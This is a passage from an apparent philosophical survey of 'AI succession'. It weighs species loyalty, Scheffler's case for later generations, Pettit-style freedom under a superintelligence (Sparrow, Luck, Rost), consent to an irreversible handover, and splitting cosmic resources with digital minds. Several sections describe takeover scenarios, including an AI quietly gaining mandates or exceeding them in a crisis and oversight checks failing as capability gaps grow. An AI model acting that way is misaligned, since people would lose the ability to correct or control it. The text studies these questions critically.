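Some opponents of succession compare humanity to a family. A mother prefers her own children to strangers with the same qualities, and she wouldn't let anyone sterilise them so that kinder and cleverer people could take their place. Someone can likewise care about humans because they are her own kind, even if she admits that AI systems might be wiser or happier.

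This attachment allows for much change. Apes gradually became humans, and a person who objects to replacement can accept an equally gradual change in humans, as long as each generation welcomes the one that grows out of it. She objects when a new kind of being arrives from elsewhere and takes over while the old kind dies out. A lasting preserve would keep humans from dying out. But she would still be disappointed if the successors thought it cruel to bear a child who might suffer and so insisted on improving every embryo. Parents could then no longer have children like themselves.

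The family comparison supports wanting humans to exist, have descendants and live well much more strongly than it supports wanting them to rule. Most parents would be content for their children to live in a well-run country governed by other people's children. Kulveit's remark that people want their own children to inherit the future supports human rule a little more, since an heir comes to own something.

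Others defend the attachment as a kind of property right. On this view, people may keep their part of the universe, and their power over it, even if an AI would make better use of it, just as homeowners may keep a house that someone else would put to better use. This is a claim to rule only one's own share, so someone who made it could let AI systems run everything else. A preserve would satisfy the claim only if the inhabitants controlled their territory and the successors couldn't redraw its boundary whenever they liked.

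*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) reconstructs the argument of "The Human Prejudice", an essay in which the British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans. Williams thought that nothing is important from the universe's point of view, because the universe doesn't have one. People can therefore favour one another just because "human beings matter more to us", without believing that humans have cosmic importance.

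Williams imagined aliens, cleverer and better than humans, who conclude that removing human prejudices, or removing humans, would improve the universe. He compared people who resisted them to a group defending its culture against outsiders who want to "dominate or assimilate" it. The resisters would be acting on "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species". Williams thought this was a familiar idea that people already use when they give someone special consideration simply for being human.

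The phrase "dominate or assimilate" suggests that bare survival wouldn't satisfy this loyalty. People can be dominated or assimilated and still survive, as when they live under foreign rule or their children all speak the conquerors' language. But a group can defend its culture without wanting to rule anyone else. Grau notes that Williams had discussed in an earlier book whether humans and aliens might choose a confederation or a non-aggression pact. Neither requires humans to rule the aliens. Permanent self-government in a territory of their own might give Williams's resisters most of what they were fighting for. But Williams was explaining why resistance would make sense, and he didn't say on what terms it should stop.

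### Why the living need later generations

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that a childless last generation would be a catastrophe even if nobody mistreated it. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death. He first asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He then turns to a scenario without a violent end, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has given birth for more than 25 years but everyone can still live to a natural age.

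Scheffler expects that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do and drift into apathy and despair. He finds this remarkable because everyone now alive will die anyway, and people don't treat that as a catastrophe. The infertile world differs only in that no new people come afterwards. In that respect, he concludes, the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to people than their own survival.

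Scheffler doesn't think the last generation would worry only about who would look after it. He imagines a case very close to succession, in which "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" guarantee everyone's comfort in old age, and finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. If he is right, AI successors couldn't make up for the absence of children, however well they cared for the last generation.

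In a footnote, he also considers whether other beings could take the children's place, imagining a new species of nonhuman persons that appears on Earth just as humans disappear. He thinks they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that people would find them "just as good as the survival of our own". Similarly, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose building humanoid robots to carry on the best human characteristics, as a last resort if climate change or incurable viruses were about to end humanity. Someone who badly wanted humans to continue could support that plan, since it would take effect only if humans couldn't survive.

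In a later book, Scheffler wrote that what matters to people is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue", a claim that Crocker (2021) quotes and disputes. Crocker argues that people would and should care about those who come after them for the same reasons even if the causal links between them were very unfamiliar. If so, uploads might count as a later generation, and perhaps so might AI systems shaped by human culture. That would help successionists, though they would still have to show that people could love such beings or share traditions with them.

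People don't seem to need humanity to last forever. Scheffler thinks they need it to last for "a healthy and indefinitely long period after our own deaths", and he isn't sure they have a reason to stop there. A preserve that might end in a million years would last long enough. Moravec's pension might have ended after a couple of generations, and anyone who knew when it would end would find that much harder to live with.

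Scheffler admits that all this is conjecture about how people would feel. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that even the doomsday and infertility scenarios might preserve value and meaning. Scheffler thinks that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would probably still matter a good deal. People could also grieve for the end of humanity without finding their own lives any less worth living. Still, it's hard to believe that most people would take the news of universal infertility calmly, and the objection to a childless preserve requires only that they wouldn't.

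### Would it be enough for later people to exist?

Scheffler's examples suggest that the mere existence of later people would keep some human projects worthwhile but not others. In a lasting preserve, a novelist could expect readers in a century, and grandchildren could sing the old songs and celebrate the old festivals. Cancer research loses its point in an infertile world because there will soon be no patients. A preserve would have patients, but human researchers might still not be needed, because the successors could presumably find the cure themselves and might have found it long ago.

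His more general statements also suggest that he wants more than the survival of a human population. He says people form their values while taking for granted that human life is "a thriving, ongoing enterprise". According to the summary of *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (Scheffler, 2018), people have reasons to want the chain of generations to persist "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". He describes valuing as "a way of trying to control time", since anyone who values something claims a say in how the future should go.

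Little in Scheffler's argument, which doesn't address who should rule, implies that humans must govern AI systems. People already know that they will die and lose control of what they value, and Scheffler expects later generations to change their values in ways that people today wouldn't welcome. But somebody has to be able to carry on human projects, and humans who were well cared for but confined could do very little of that.

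### Something to do in a preserve

Philosophers have asked what people would live for if machines did everything useful. John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), worries that automation will cut the link between people's efforts and what happens in the world, but argues that a life built largely around games could still be good. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case, in which machines would also be better at things people do outside work, such as raising children. Some purposes might remain even then, because people often care who does a thing as well as whether it gets done. For example, mourners would rather hear a funeral speech written by the dead woman's son than a better one written by a machine.

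Scheffler is less confident about games. He calls them "self-contained bubbles of significance". A Monopoly player cares about putting a hotel on a square but knows that it means nothing once the game is over. He suspects that people enjoy this partly as a relief from things that matter, so games might lose their appeal in a life that contained little else. But he thinks people might instead cling to them as a substitute, like the characters in James's novel who lavish attention on dolls and pets because there are no babies.

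These doubts apply most directly to people living on Moravec's pension. People in a bare preserve might be better off in this respect, because they would have to support themselves. But their work would be necessary only if the successors refused to help. If everyone knew that machines would deliver food after a bad harvest, farming would become something like a sport, but without that help children could starve. Successors would therefore find it hard to offer people both real responsibility and complete safety.

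Raising children is probably the best exception. Even if a machine could do it more skilfully, most children would want their own parents, so the parents' efforts would still matter to somebody. A childless last generation would lose this purpose as well as its descendants.

### Is the attachment a prejudice?

Successionists can reply that loyalty to humans is favouritism, no better than loyalty to a race or a sex. Larry Page meant this when he accused Musk of speciesism. If digital minds can think and feel as people do, it seems arbitrary to prefer biological ones.

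A utilitarian can use this reply to argue for ending humanity. *Eigenism* (2026) rejects this conclusion but explains its appeal: if digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy, utilitarian logic implies that we should "repeal and replace ourselves entirely". The difference in energy use could be large. If one person's food, air and buildings require 100 kilowatts, the same power could run 5,000 digital minds as efficient as a human brain.

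People who want humanity to continue can't justify this just by pointing out that human lives are good. Lavazza and Vilaça report Murphy's argument that if the benefits of living are the reason to perpetuate humanity, they could equally justify letting humans die out in favour of enhanced descendants who enjoyed greater benefits.

Scheffler avoids this difficulty by not relying on benefits. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in a review of his 2018 book that he thinks the broadly utilitarian account wrongly reduces concern for future generations to moral duty. He instead offers reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. More happy strangers wouldn't automatically satisfy these reasons, just as they wouldn't console someone who had lost a friend. But a successionist can still ask why anyone who doesn't share these attachments should respect them.

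Williams answered that the critics' own view is no better justified. If they think rationality or sentience should count and species shouldn't, they have to explain why. They could say that people value these qualities, but people also value being human. If they say instead that the qualities are simply better, they are imagining them "cheered on by the universe". The University of Oregon's notice for his lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, quotes him as saying that the charge of prejudice rests on "a deep misconception".

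That seems hasty. Someone can think that suffering is bad wherever it occurs without supposing that the universe has an opinion. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, makes this point and adds that, unlike "it's human", a reason such as having a complex culture can also count in favour of animals. The notes also discuss which group loyalties are acceptable. Loyalty to friends is usually fine and loyalty to a race isn't, so calling something a loyalty does little to show whether it is acceptable.

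Williams did see differences between favouring humans and racism. Racists tend to offer excuses, such as false claims about intelligence, while people who favour humans rarely feel they need a further reason. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that this difference is accidental, because racists could drop their excuses and defenders of humanity could invent some. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and never claimed the difference proved that favouring humans is innocent.

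Williams also observed that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas "other animals will never come of age". That is true of cattle, but AI successors could argue their own case at least as well as any human, and they might well ask humans to justify the human case.

An attachment to humanity is easier to defend against the charge of bias when acting on it takes less from others. Grau defends only the claim that being human can be one moral consideration among others, and leaves open how much it counts. A father may feed his own daughter before a stranger's, but if he is a judge, he may not acquit her of a crime because she is his daughter. Keeping one habitable planet for humans would take very little from anyone else, but loyalty to one's own kind is a poor excuse for ruling every other mind within reach, which would take a great deal from them.

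If people may favour their own kind simply because it is theirs, AI successors may presumably favour theirs too, and they would have the power to act on it. Loyalty to their own kind explains why humans want to continue, but it gives a non-human successor no reason to let them. To give it one, humans would need a principle that both sides could accept, such as a rule that no kind of mind may take what another needs to live.

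## Can people be free if they live by the successors' permission?

Successors could leave humans a habitable territory, let them have children and never interfere with them, yet keep the power to change any of this whenever they liked. Even a rule against taking what another mind needs would protect people only as long as the successors chose to follow it. On one old view of freedom, people in that position are unfree however kindly their rulers behave.

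### Freedom as having no master

The Romans defined a free person by contrast with a slave, who lived under a master's power. A slave with an indulgent master might do as he liked all day, but only by permission. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has built a modern theory of freedom on this contrast. In his book *Republicanism* (1997), he holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

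1. It is able to interfere with the other party.
2. It can do so arbitrarily, meaning as it pleases.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other party could otherwise make.

Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, which is subjection to someone's arbitrary power to interfere in one's choices. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts force as interference, along with penalizing an option and deceiving or manipulating people about it. Power is arbitrary if nothing obliges its holder to respect the interests of those affected, as they see them. A tax collector who enforces a law that citizens can challenge and repeal therefore interferes with them without dominating them. The choices that matter most are basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, moving house and changing jobs, which everyone in a society can exercise at once.

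The more familiar idea of freedom is non-interference, or negative liberty, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended. Berlin compared options to doors and thought a free person needs all of them open, even those she doesn't want to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit agrees but adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors. If successors left every door open, people would be free by Berlin's standard but not by Pettit's, because the successors could still shut them. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book* reports Pettit's example of the American colonies, where the British crown's power to interfere was reason enough for revolt, even though the crown did not always use it.

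Pettit uses an "eyeball test" to judge how much protection people need. They pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them. This doesn't require equal wealth. The test depends on the reasons people have rather than how they feel, so a slave is unfree even if defiant, and timidity alone doesn't make a citizen unfree. On this account, the subjects of Tegmark's hidden "protector god" would be unfree even if they were sure they governed themselves.

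Critics object that this standard makes freedom impossible, because a large enough group of your neighbours could always band together and overpower you. Pettit replies that living under an existing agent's power is different from facing a risk that such an agent will arise. No superintelligence exists today, so none dominates anyone. Under succession, one would hold power over humans, and Pettit would object to that power even if the superintelligence were very unlikely to use it.

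One of these critics, the political philosopher Niko Kolodny, thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, which means having to live as another person's inferior. As Pettit presents Kolodny's view, subordination can happen only between individual human beings, and only if the stronger use or welcome their power or the weaker submit to it. Kolodny allows that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable, but on his view humans would have a weaker complaint against successors who left them alone than against a human emperor. Someone who would resent the emperor but not the successors may be reacting to rank more than to power.

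### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to the prospect, attributed to Minsky, of humans as pets. He is answering people who hope to build "friendly" AI, meaning superintelligence that cares about human interests. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. Whoever can interfere in people's choices without being answerable to them dominates them, even if that power is never used.
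3. Power is answerable to people only if they can check it and, in the last resort, overthrow whoever holds it.
4. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and they would be unfree.
6. Freedom is important enough that people should try hard to avoid losing it.
7. So they have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

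Sparrow takes the fourth premise from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is likely. The premise needs little defence in a discussion of succession, because people who could still check the successors would not be disempowered. Sparrow also expects people to suffer from their dependence. They would have reason to flatter the AI, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

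Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only in people's interests would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Freedom has to be resilient, so people aren't free if their liberty would disappear when the ruler changed its mind. Even helpful interference is compatible with freedom only if people could resist it.

Another is an AI that asks people what they want and then does it, more like a civil service than a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can help people pursue their own goals. But he thinks power over free people must be "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must give citizens reasons they can accept and must lose power if they fail to convince them. Nobody could force a superintelligence to give way, even if it listened patiently.

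The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that never wants to harm anyone, which he admits pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He replies that people are still subject to the AI's will if it could harm them should it want to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He is unsure whether such a machine would count as an agent, and doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He adds that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of human interests.

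This last worry deserves more weight than Sparrow gives it. Pettit wants people to control the power that others have over them, so restraint that comes only from the ruler's character isn't enough. A machine whose kindness couldn't be altered would follow its designers' idea of what people need. A woman born three centuries later would be safe from malice, but she could neither change that idea nor overthrow the machine.

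### Luck's reply

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that humans would want to be the family pet and "be taken care of all the time". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares the stakes to air travel. Passengers accept a small risk of a crash because the flight will normally arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a traumatic few days, they would refuse to board whatever the odds. Similarly, if even friendly AI would be terrible, nobody needs to calculate how likely AI is to be friendly.

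Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, condenses Sparrow's argument to this: people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them, so they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. He then substitutes God for the superintelligence, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers from these attributes that God is also perfectly good.

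Sparrow's answers seem to apply equally to this God. God's goodness wouldn't be enough to prevent domination. God's willingness to listen wouldn't prevent it either, since nobody could remove God from power. People also couldn't look God in the eye as an equal. Believers regard God as an agent even though God cannot want anything evil, so Luck thinks a machine with similar limits might be an agent too. He concludes that anyone who wants a good God to exist must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

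Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. An AI that can never act against human interests would let them destroy or dominate all sentient life, while one that can would stop them. Luck considers the second outcome better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity. He calls the right amount of freedom "optimal", meaning as much as people can have while something could still interfere when it is right to do so.

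Luck also compares this to family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should dominate their children to some extent, though as little as possible, because preventing it entirely would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. Luck uses the comparison to argue only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults resemble children. He thinks that if building a friendly superintelligence would be bad, the loss of freedom wouldn't be the reason, provided the ruler was of the right kind. But he isn't particularly confident that it would be.

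### Is a superintelligence enough like God?

Luck's argument shows that domination can't settle the matter without regard to what the dominator is like, unless one accepts the same conclusion about God. Some people do, such as the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who has written that he hopes there is no God.

But someone can want God to exist and still oppose building a superintelligence. Swinburne's God is certain to be good, so a person who wishes for that God isn't risking a cruel one. Engineers would have to judge a machine's character on imperfect evidence, and couldn't correct the mistake if they were wrong. Successors might also want the matter and energy that people depend on, which God wouldn't need.

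The story about aliens supports a power to stop atrocities, but that power needn't cover everything people do or be beyond their control. In *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, Beaumont reads the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill as holding that just coercion can take away people's freedom to dominate others without making them dominated themselves. A court in which humans and aliens both had a say might restrain humanity in this way. Luck compares only two kinds of AI and doesn't consider a restraint that humans would help control.

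Parenting is a poor model for permanent rule. Parents' power shrinks as their children grow and normally ends at adulthood, whereas disempowered humans would never become independent. Courts can also take children away from parents who abuse their power.

Luck could make a better argument. He quotes Pettit's remark that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a republic without domination. Today, people are often at the mercy of employers, violent husbands or the police. Successors who ended all this would replace many masters with one, which might never interfere. Someone living under a brutal government might reasonably accept that. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He and Luck agree that people would lose freedom under a friendly superintelligence, and differ mainly over how bad that would be.

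### Would a vote remove the objection?

A handover might follow a vote, and consent usually matters. It is most of the difference between surgery and a stabbing.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone willingly sells himself into slavery. His reason was that society lets people make their own choices out of respect for their liberty, but this person gives up all future use of it in one act. Mill accepted that ordinary life requires people to limit their freedom in particular ways, but he objected to giving it up altogether. An irrevocable handover to AI would give up everyone's freedom in this way.

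The comparison is imperfect, because a handover might be the only way to avoid something worse. The AI lab employee whom Teslo met preferred disempowerment to everyone's death, and many people would vote the same way if those were the options. Their consent would be a good reason to go ahead, but they would be choosing under threat, like a man who sensibly gives a robber his wallet, and consenting wouldn't make them free afterwards.

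Not everyone would agree, either. If all eight billion people voted and 70 per cent were in favour, 2.4 billion would come under the successors' rule against their will. Even with 99 per cent in favour, 80 million would. Democracies impose decisions on the losing side all the time, and Pettit uses his "tough-luck test" to explain when this is acceptable. If people share control of the government equally, the losers can regard a decision as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will. They can also try to reverse it at the next election. An irrevocable handover would end the shared control that made losing tolerable.

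Pettit would let citizens amend their constitution, perhaps by a large majority in a referendum, but not in ways that give one group power over the rest or reduce anyone's access to control over government. A permanent handover to AI would end everyone's control, including that of the people who voted for it, so it seems no majority could legitimately choose it.

Later generations couldn't vote. If the population stayed at eight billion and everyone lived for 80 years, about 100 million people would be born each year. After 80 years none of the voters would be alive, and after 1,000 years 100 billion people would have been born under a decision they had no part in.

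People always inherit arrangements they didn't choose, but those born after an irrevocable handover couldn't change theirs. Thomas Jefferson thought even ordinary constitutions bound the living too tightly, and suggested in 1789 that they should expire after 19 years. Most countries have found this unnecessary because people born under a constitution can amend it. A generation that agrees to an irrevocable handover decides for all later generations, whereas refusing leaves the next generation free to agree to one. This is a strong reason to wait, unless waiting is more dangerous than handing over control.

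### Power that people can take back

Pettit gives an example of someone who grants power over himself without losing his freedom. A man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only after a day's notice. If he asks for the key one evening and she refuses, she interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because he can have it back the next day. If she could keep it for as long as she liked, he would depend on her goodwill.

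A handover might work the same way on paper. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines a superintelligence with a narrow official role, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the role, and must periodically renew it. Even assuming that the AI tries to do its job, Rost concludes that it would dominate people, because a legal right to override it is useless without the practical ability to do so. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming an institution or replacing its officials, but neither would help if the problem were the gap in ability between people and the AI.

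Rost compares this with the Roman dictatorship. In an emergency, the Senate could give one man full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus was appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days, and resigned. The system worked while dictators had to live among people who could punish them. It failed when Julius Caesar, whose legions had already won him a civil war, became dictator for life in 44 BC.

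Revocable power can also become irrevocable without anyone breaking the terms, and people could consent to every step without wanting the final outcome. Rost describes legislatures that see the AI do one job well and vote to give it another. Each decision is reasonable and democratic, but eventually the legislatures have little authority left. In a crisis, the AI might exceed its mandate, and people grateful for the result might approve afterwards. A renewal vote would also mean little once nobody knew how to run the power grid without the AI.

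### How free each arrangement would be

Domination comes in degrees, so some arrangements would leave people freer than others. People in a preserve might not meet the successors for centuries. They could govern themselves and treat one another as equals, but they would still depend on whoever could move the preserve's boundary or close it.

Under Pettit's definition, an agent dominates people to the extent that it can interfere with them without much difficulty or danger. People might therefore reduce the successors' domination by making interference harder or more dangerous, even if they remained weaker. If sparing Earth takes only a billionth of the successors' resources, a credible threat to destroy slightly more than that might deter patient successors. But the threat would also give the successors a reason to disarm people or kill them first, and people who could still make it wouldn't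 be fully disempowered.

Retired people would be more like employees whose boss can fire them at will, since the successors could stop paying them. Moravec's plan is better because human voters write the laws built into the companies. Each generation can revise these laws, unlike the fixed kindness that Sparrow discusses. As long as voters could do this, people would be free in Pettit's sense, and succession would not yet have happened. This freedom would end if companies manipulated voters as Moravec expected them to manipulate customers, because misleading people about their options is a form of interference.

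Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. If the successors kept such laws to protect a human minority, a person might face any single AI without fear, because the other AIs would punish it for attacking her. But she would still be subject to the AIs that made the laws. Roman slaves were in a similar position from the second century AD. The law began to punish masters who killed their own slaves without good reason, which made slaves safer but left them unfree.

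Giving each human and each AI one vote wouldn't help much, because AI systems could copy themselves until human votes hardly counted. Humans would need a veto over laws that affected them, and some way to enforce it.

### Making successors answerable

Pettit wants citizens to control their government in three ways. Courts, separate branches of government and entrenched rights limit what it can do. Public information, free media and protest let people challenge it. Elections and open appointments let them choose who holds office. Successors could create versions of all of these, which would be worth having under a friendly ruler because they would help it notice and correct its mistakes.

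They would be much weaker as checks on an unfriendly ruler. In human institutions, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank may be secretive, for example, but its governor still has to answer questions from legislators, who can change the bank's mandate. Rost argues that under a superintelligence these checks would fail together, because they all depend on people being able to judge what it is doing. People who couldn't follow its reasoning wouldn't know whether its answers were honest, or when to use any other powers they had.

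Dividing power among several AIs is more promising. Rost suggests that systems with different objectives could check one another, though he leaves that case for separate treatment. Some could act as advocates for humans, explaining what the others were doing and blocking violations of human rights. If the AIs chose these advocates, people would have no control over their protectors. If people could appoint and dismiss the advocates, and the other AIs couldn't override them, the successors would be answerable to humans. The succession would be incomplete, because people would have kept some control over the future.

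The safest time to set up such a system would be before any handover, because afterwards people could only ask for it. A friendly successor might still agree, as a kind master can free a slave. Rost acknowledges that a superintelligence might reason its way to accepting human correction. If it then gave people an irrevocable way to stop it, they would no longer be living by its permission.

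## What is lost if humans keep Earth and AI takes the rest?

People could govern themselves on Earth and still lose everything beyond it. A civilisation starting from Earth could reach roughly 10²¹ stars. If they all shone like the Sun, the sunlight reaching Earth would be about 4 parts in 10³¹ of their combined output. If AI successors use the rest for ends that nobody should value, keeping Earth preserves almost none of the future's potential value. For people who think mainly about the long run, this is the chief objection to succession, and human survival hardly weakens it.

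In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said that what kind of small future humans might get "doesn't much matter" compared with what happens to cosmic resources. Greenblatt thinks extinction is much less likely than Soares does, but in his notes for Redwood Research he agrees that a takeover that spared people would probably still make the future much less good. He therefore thinks that expecting 90 per cent of people to die, rather than 25 per cent, shouldn't change anyone's actions much.

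In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued that permanent disempowerment, with humans alive on a tiny share of cosmic resources, is the outcome to expect if AI development stays on its present course, and that people who report a low chance of "doom" often leave it out of their estimates. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar distinction in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the same year, where "surviving" means avoiding a near-total loss of the future's value. Humans who lived on beside a universe of paperclips would not have survived in his sense.

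But Shulman argued that most people care more about their families' lives than about the cosmos. He compared overstating the danger of death to a climate activist's claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares replied that many people say they mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and those they love, but he guessed, without offering evidence, that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken. Scheffler's work suggests that people care about what happens after their deaths, but mostly that later generations carry on for a long time, which they could do on Earth alone.

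The two also imagined a small share differently. Soares described humanity confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level". Shulman said that successors could avoid both restrictions while giving up little. People with a tiny part of a very rich universe might be able to cure every disease and visit several other stars.

### What the successors do with the rest

The size of the loss depends on what the successors are like. Scott Alexander contrasts two possibilities in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In the optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments and make art that humans could no more follow than a caveman could follow *Ulysses*. The story counts as optimistic whether humans stay on Earth or die out. In the pessimistic story, a machine without consciousness kills everyone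 and turns the galaxy into paperclips. If that machine spared Earth, the rest of the galaxy would still contain only paperclips.

Alexander fears that consciousness may accompany only a few kinds of information processing, in which case very capable successors might feel nothing. If value requires experience, their lives would then have no value in themselves. But an unconscious machine could still fill its galaxies with conscious creatures.

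*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses a 2018 post in which Paul Christiano separates the question of whether an AI can suffer, so that people can wrong it, from the question of whether it has aims that would be good to fulfil. Christiano thinks the second question matters more for the long-run future. He worries that people who rightly want conscious AIs treated well will also conclude that whatever those AIs choose must be good. Developers could make this mistake easier to make by building AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic.

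Successors might instead have good lives but aims that mean nothing to humans. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people dismiss this case too quickly because they picture a paperclip-maker. AIs with arbitrary aims could still be conscious and find satisfaction in achieving them, which a utilitarian should count. Christiano is more doubtful. He says that thinking of AIs as humanity's children is no more accurate than thinking of them as corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange equivalent of profit. In the discussion of his post, he added that any valuable experiences an AI's projects produced as a by-product would probably be too few to matter much, because nobody would be trying to produce them.

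Suppose an AI built to make paperclips used a millionth of its resources to run conscious, contented workers. They would have the output of 10¹⁵ stars, which could support vastly more happy lives than Earth ever will. But a civilisation devoted to good lives could do a million times as much, so nearly all the value of the best possible future would still be lost. The workers might also not be contented, because a successor indifferent to their feelings might find that fear or pain made them work harder.

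Less would be lost if the successors shared much of what humans value. Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must achieve more than 90 per cent of the value an aligned AI would. He was considering what the AI would do with other stars and galaxies, and set aside what happened to people on Earth. He said that, if forced to guess, he would expect the flourishing of unaligned AIs to recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align them, but that further thought might move this figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

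Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if an unaligned one were probably a good successor, because people could then think for longer before making any irreversible decision. Alexander has reservations about how the successors gain power. He imagines an admirable alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, and expects that even Larry Page would side with the humans. He thinks such beings are less superior than they believe, because they violate basic rights to life, liberty and property. Successors who left humans safely on Earth would escape much of this criticism, unless humans also had a rightful claim to the stars.

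One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that other civilisations may also have a claim to the galaxies within reach. If valuable alien life would otherwise have used some of them, an expanding AI with worthless aims would destroy more than humanity's future. That would be worse than a nuclear war that killed all humans but left those galaxies to the aliens, and sparing Earth would hardly reduce the difference.

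### Nearly everything for one side, and nearly enough for the other

Humans and digital minds might do better to share. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary", for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They argue that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways.

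Digital minds could run thousands of times faster than brains, so they could experience thousands of years in one calendar year. They could want things that are very easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. They might also feel greater pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could instead design minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst pains.

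Easy copying is another of their routes, but *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that it shows only that copies can gain more as a group. For example, a trillion copies might jointly gain more from a power station than one woman does, though none of them gains more than she would. Someone who adds up wellbeing will favour the copies, but someone who compares claims one person at a time may not.

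A total utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, would seem to want super-beneficiaries to have everything, even if humanity perished. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. They say the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best outcome for a total utilitarian, and that it may be more than 90 per cent as desirable as the best outcome from an ordinary human perspective.

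The utilitarian figure is correct if wellbeing rises in proportion to resources. The human share is then worth between nothing and 0.01 per cent of the total, depending on how efficiently humans use it. Humans could do serious harm with it only if they produced misery about 10,000 times as efficiently as the digital minds produced happiness. Shulman and Bostrom would guard against this with a shared ban on methods of creating extremely bad lives, which humans could accept because they can thrive without such methods.

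The human figure depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value to people. Shulman and Bostrom give no formula, but a logarithmic one is a reasonable test, since it makes each tenfold increase equally valuable. Suppose today's energy use has a value of zero and all 10²¹ stars are like the Sun. Their output is about 2 × 10³⁴ times what humanity uses now, or 34.3 tenfold increases. With 0.01 per cent of that output, humans would have four fewer tenfold increases, leaving 30.3, or 88 per cent of the full value. To reach 90 per cent, the total output would have to be about 500,000 times larger.

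| What humans receive | Value if each extra star counts equally | Value on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4 parts in 10³¹ | 12% |
| The Sun | 1 part in 10²¹ | 39% |
| One galaxy like the Milky Way | 1 part in 4 billion | 72% |
| 0.01% of everything | 0.01% | 88% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% |

The split is much more generous than leaving humans only Earth, since it would give them roughly 410,000 galaxies, or about 13 million stars for each person now alive. Keeping only Earth scores badly in both columns, but the 12 per cent figure assumes that life at today's standard is worth nothing. Someone who cares mostly about whether her children live would score Earth far higher, as Shulman expects most people to.

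Salib and Goldstein argue that the risks of war can make both sides prefer a peaceful division, and this applies here too. If each side regards the other's victory as worthless, humans who judge outcomes on the logarithmic scale and total utilitarians on the digital side both gain from the split whenever the humans' chance of winning a war is between 0.01 and 88 per cent. Humans who had already lost control would probably be below that range.

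### Values that make the split a bad bargain

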